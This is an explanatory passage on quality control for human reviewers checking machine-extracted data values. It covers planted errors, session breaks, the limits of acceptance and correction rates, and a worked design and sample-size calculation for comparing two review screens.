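Some researchers have deliberately told people that they missed more targets than they really did. This made people more willing to report a target, and in one mammography task it reversed the usual bias. An employer who did this would be lying to staff about their work, and staff would have good reason to ignore later feedback. True feedback on planted errors seems safer. When a reviewer rejects a value that wasn't planted, the interface should show only that it wasn't planted, because the value may still be wrong.

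### Breaks and rotation

There is little direct evidence on how long a person should check data without a break. Beck's, Levy's and Gould's teams didn't vary session length. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, reports that performance on other monitoring tasks with rare targets often falls within 30 minutes, or within five to ten if the task is demanding. One study of airport screeners found a decline after ten minutes when the workload was high. Screeners at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied changed position about every 20 minutes.

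Data reviewers usually set their own pace and can look away between values, so their attention may last longer. A team can test this by spreading planted errors evenly over the day and comparing detection rates in the first and last half-hours of each session. With a total of 100 planted errors in the first half-hours and 100 in the last, the difference has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the test would reveal only a steep decline. Rotating reviewers to another kind of work is easy enough to try in the meantime, though Parasuraman and Manzey's account of attention suggests that people should alternate between tasks rather than do both at once.

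### What the log can reveal

An acceptance rate can't show whether a reviewer is any good. Suppose that two people each check 1,000 values, of which 20 are wrong:

| | Wrong values rejected | Correct values rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 18 | 5 | 97.7% |
| Reviewer B | 4 | 19 | 97.7% |

The same thing happens in experiments. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode only 39% of an AI's wrong advice, and about two-thirds of the advice they overrode was correct. Their overall override rate was 30.5%, close to the AI's error rate of 25%, so that rate alone could make them seem suitably critical. Changing the interface affected how often people followed the AI, but not how well they told good advice from bad.

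Time per value helps identify careless checking only at the extremes. Someone who accepts 20 values in five seconds hasn't compared them with anything. A normal time is weak evidence of careful checking, since Beck and colleagues' participants took equally long over right and wrong judgements. They also sped up, from 71 seconds on the first three tables to 48 on the rest. Some of the speedup may be because the tables differed, but a supervisor shouldn't mistake the normal effect of practice for carelessness.

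The correction rate falls when the software improves and when the reviewer stops looking. It may also leave out errors that people notice but don't correct. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and then checked an AI's ratings, some of which contained planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the ratings the AI had got right. But they revised their own ratings about as often when the AI was wrong (21%) as when it was right (17%). An expert whose own rating was already right had no reason to change it, so this isn't quite the same as failing to correct a database field. Still, a "not sure" button would record doubts that a correction rate misses.

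A log of reviewers' corrections is much more informative when some of the errors were planted. If corrections fall while reviewers still catch the same share of planted errors, the extraction software has probably improved. If both fall, the reviewers' performance needs attention. A separate audit of accepted values is still necessary, because planted errors only cover the types of error that someone thought of.

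### A trial of two screens

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new screen catches more errors than its present one. It prepares two packs of 520 fields from its own documents, with the right answers established by independent entry. Each pack contains 26 errors, a prevalence of 5%:

| Type of error | Number per pack |
|---|---|
| Misread digit | 6 |
| Value from a neighbouring row or column | 6 |
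| Wrong unit or definition | 6 |
| Field wrongly left empty | 6 |
| Value with no support in the source | 2 |

After practising on both screens, twelve of the people who normally do the work check one pack on each. Six check the first pack on the old screen and the second on the new, and the other six do the reverse. Within each group, three people start with the old screen and three with the new. This prevents an easier pack or tiredness from favouring one screen. At ten seconds per field, each pack takes about an hour and a half, so people should check the two packs on separate days.

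The number of errors depends on the smallest improvement worth finding. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from detection rate *d*₁ to *d*₂ at the usual 5% significance level,

errors judged per screen = 7.84 × [*d*₁(1 − *d*₁) + *d*₂(1 − *d*₂)] / (*d*₂ − *d*₁)²

Detecting a rise from 75% to 85% takes about 247 judgements. One person's judgements tend to resemble each other, so the team should add a margin. Beck and colleagues added 25% when they planned their study, which would bring the total here to 309. Twelve people judging 26 errors each would provide 312. Detecting a rise of only five points would take more than four times as many judgements. Results for a single error type will be precise enough to show only a large difference.

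The main outcome is the detection rate. For each reviewer, the team subtracts the rate on the old screen from the rate on the new one, then averages the twelve differences. It also records false rejections, correct values changed to wrong ones, detected errors that the reviewer corrected wrongly, and total time, including corrections.

Errors will probably be rarer in the real queue than in the trial, so the team should recalculate the error rate after review at its own prevalence. Suppose the new screen raises detection from 75% to 85% but also raises the share of correct values spoiled from 0.5% to 1%:

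| Wrong values left per 1,000 | Old screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| 5% wrong before review | 17.3 | 17.0 |
| 2% wrong before review | 9.9 | 12.8 |

The new screen is no better than the old one at the trial's error rate. In a queue where 2% of values are wrong, reviewers using the new screen leave about three more wrong values per 1,000, even though they catch more of the machine's mistakes.
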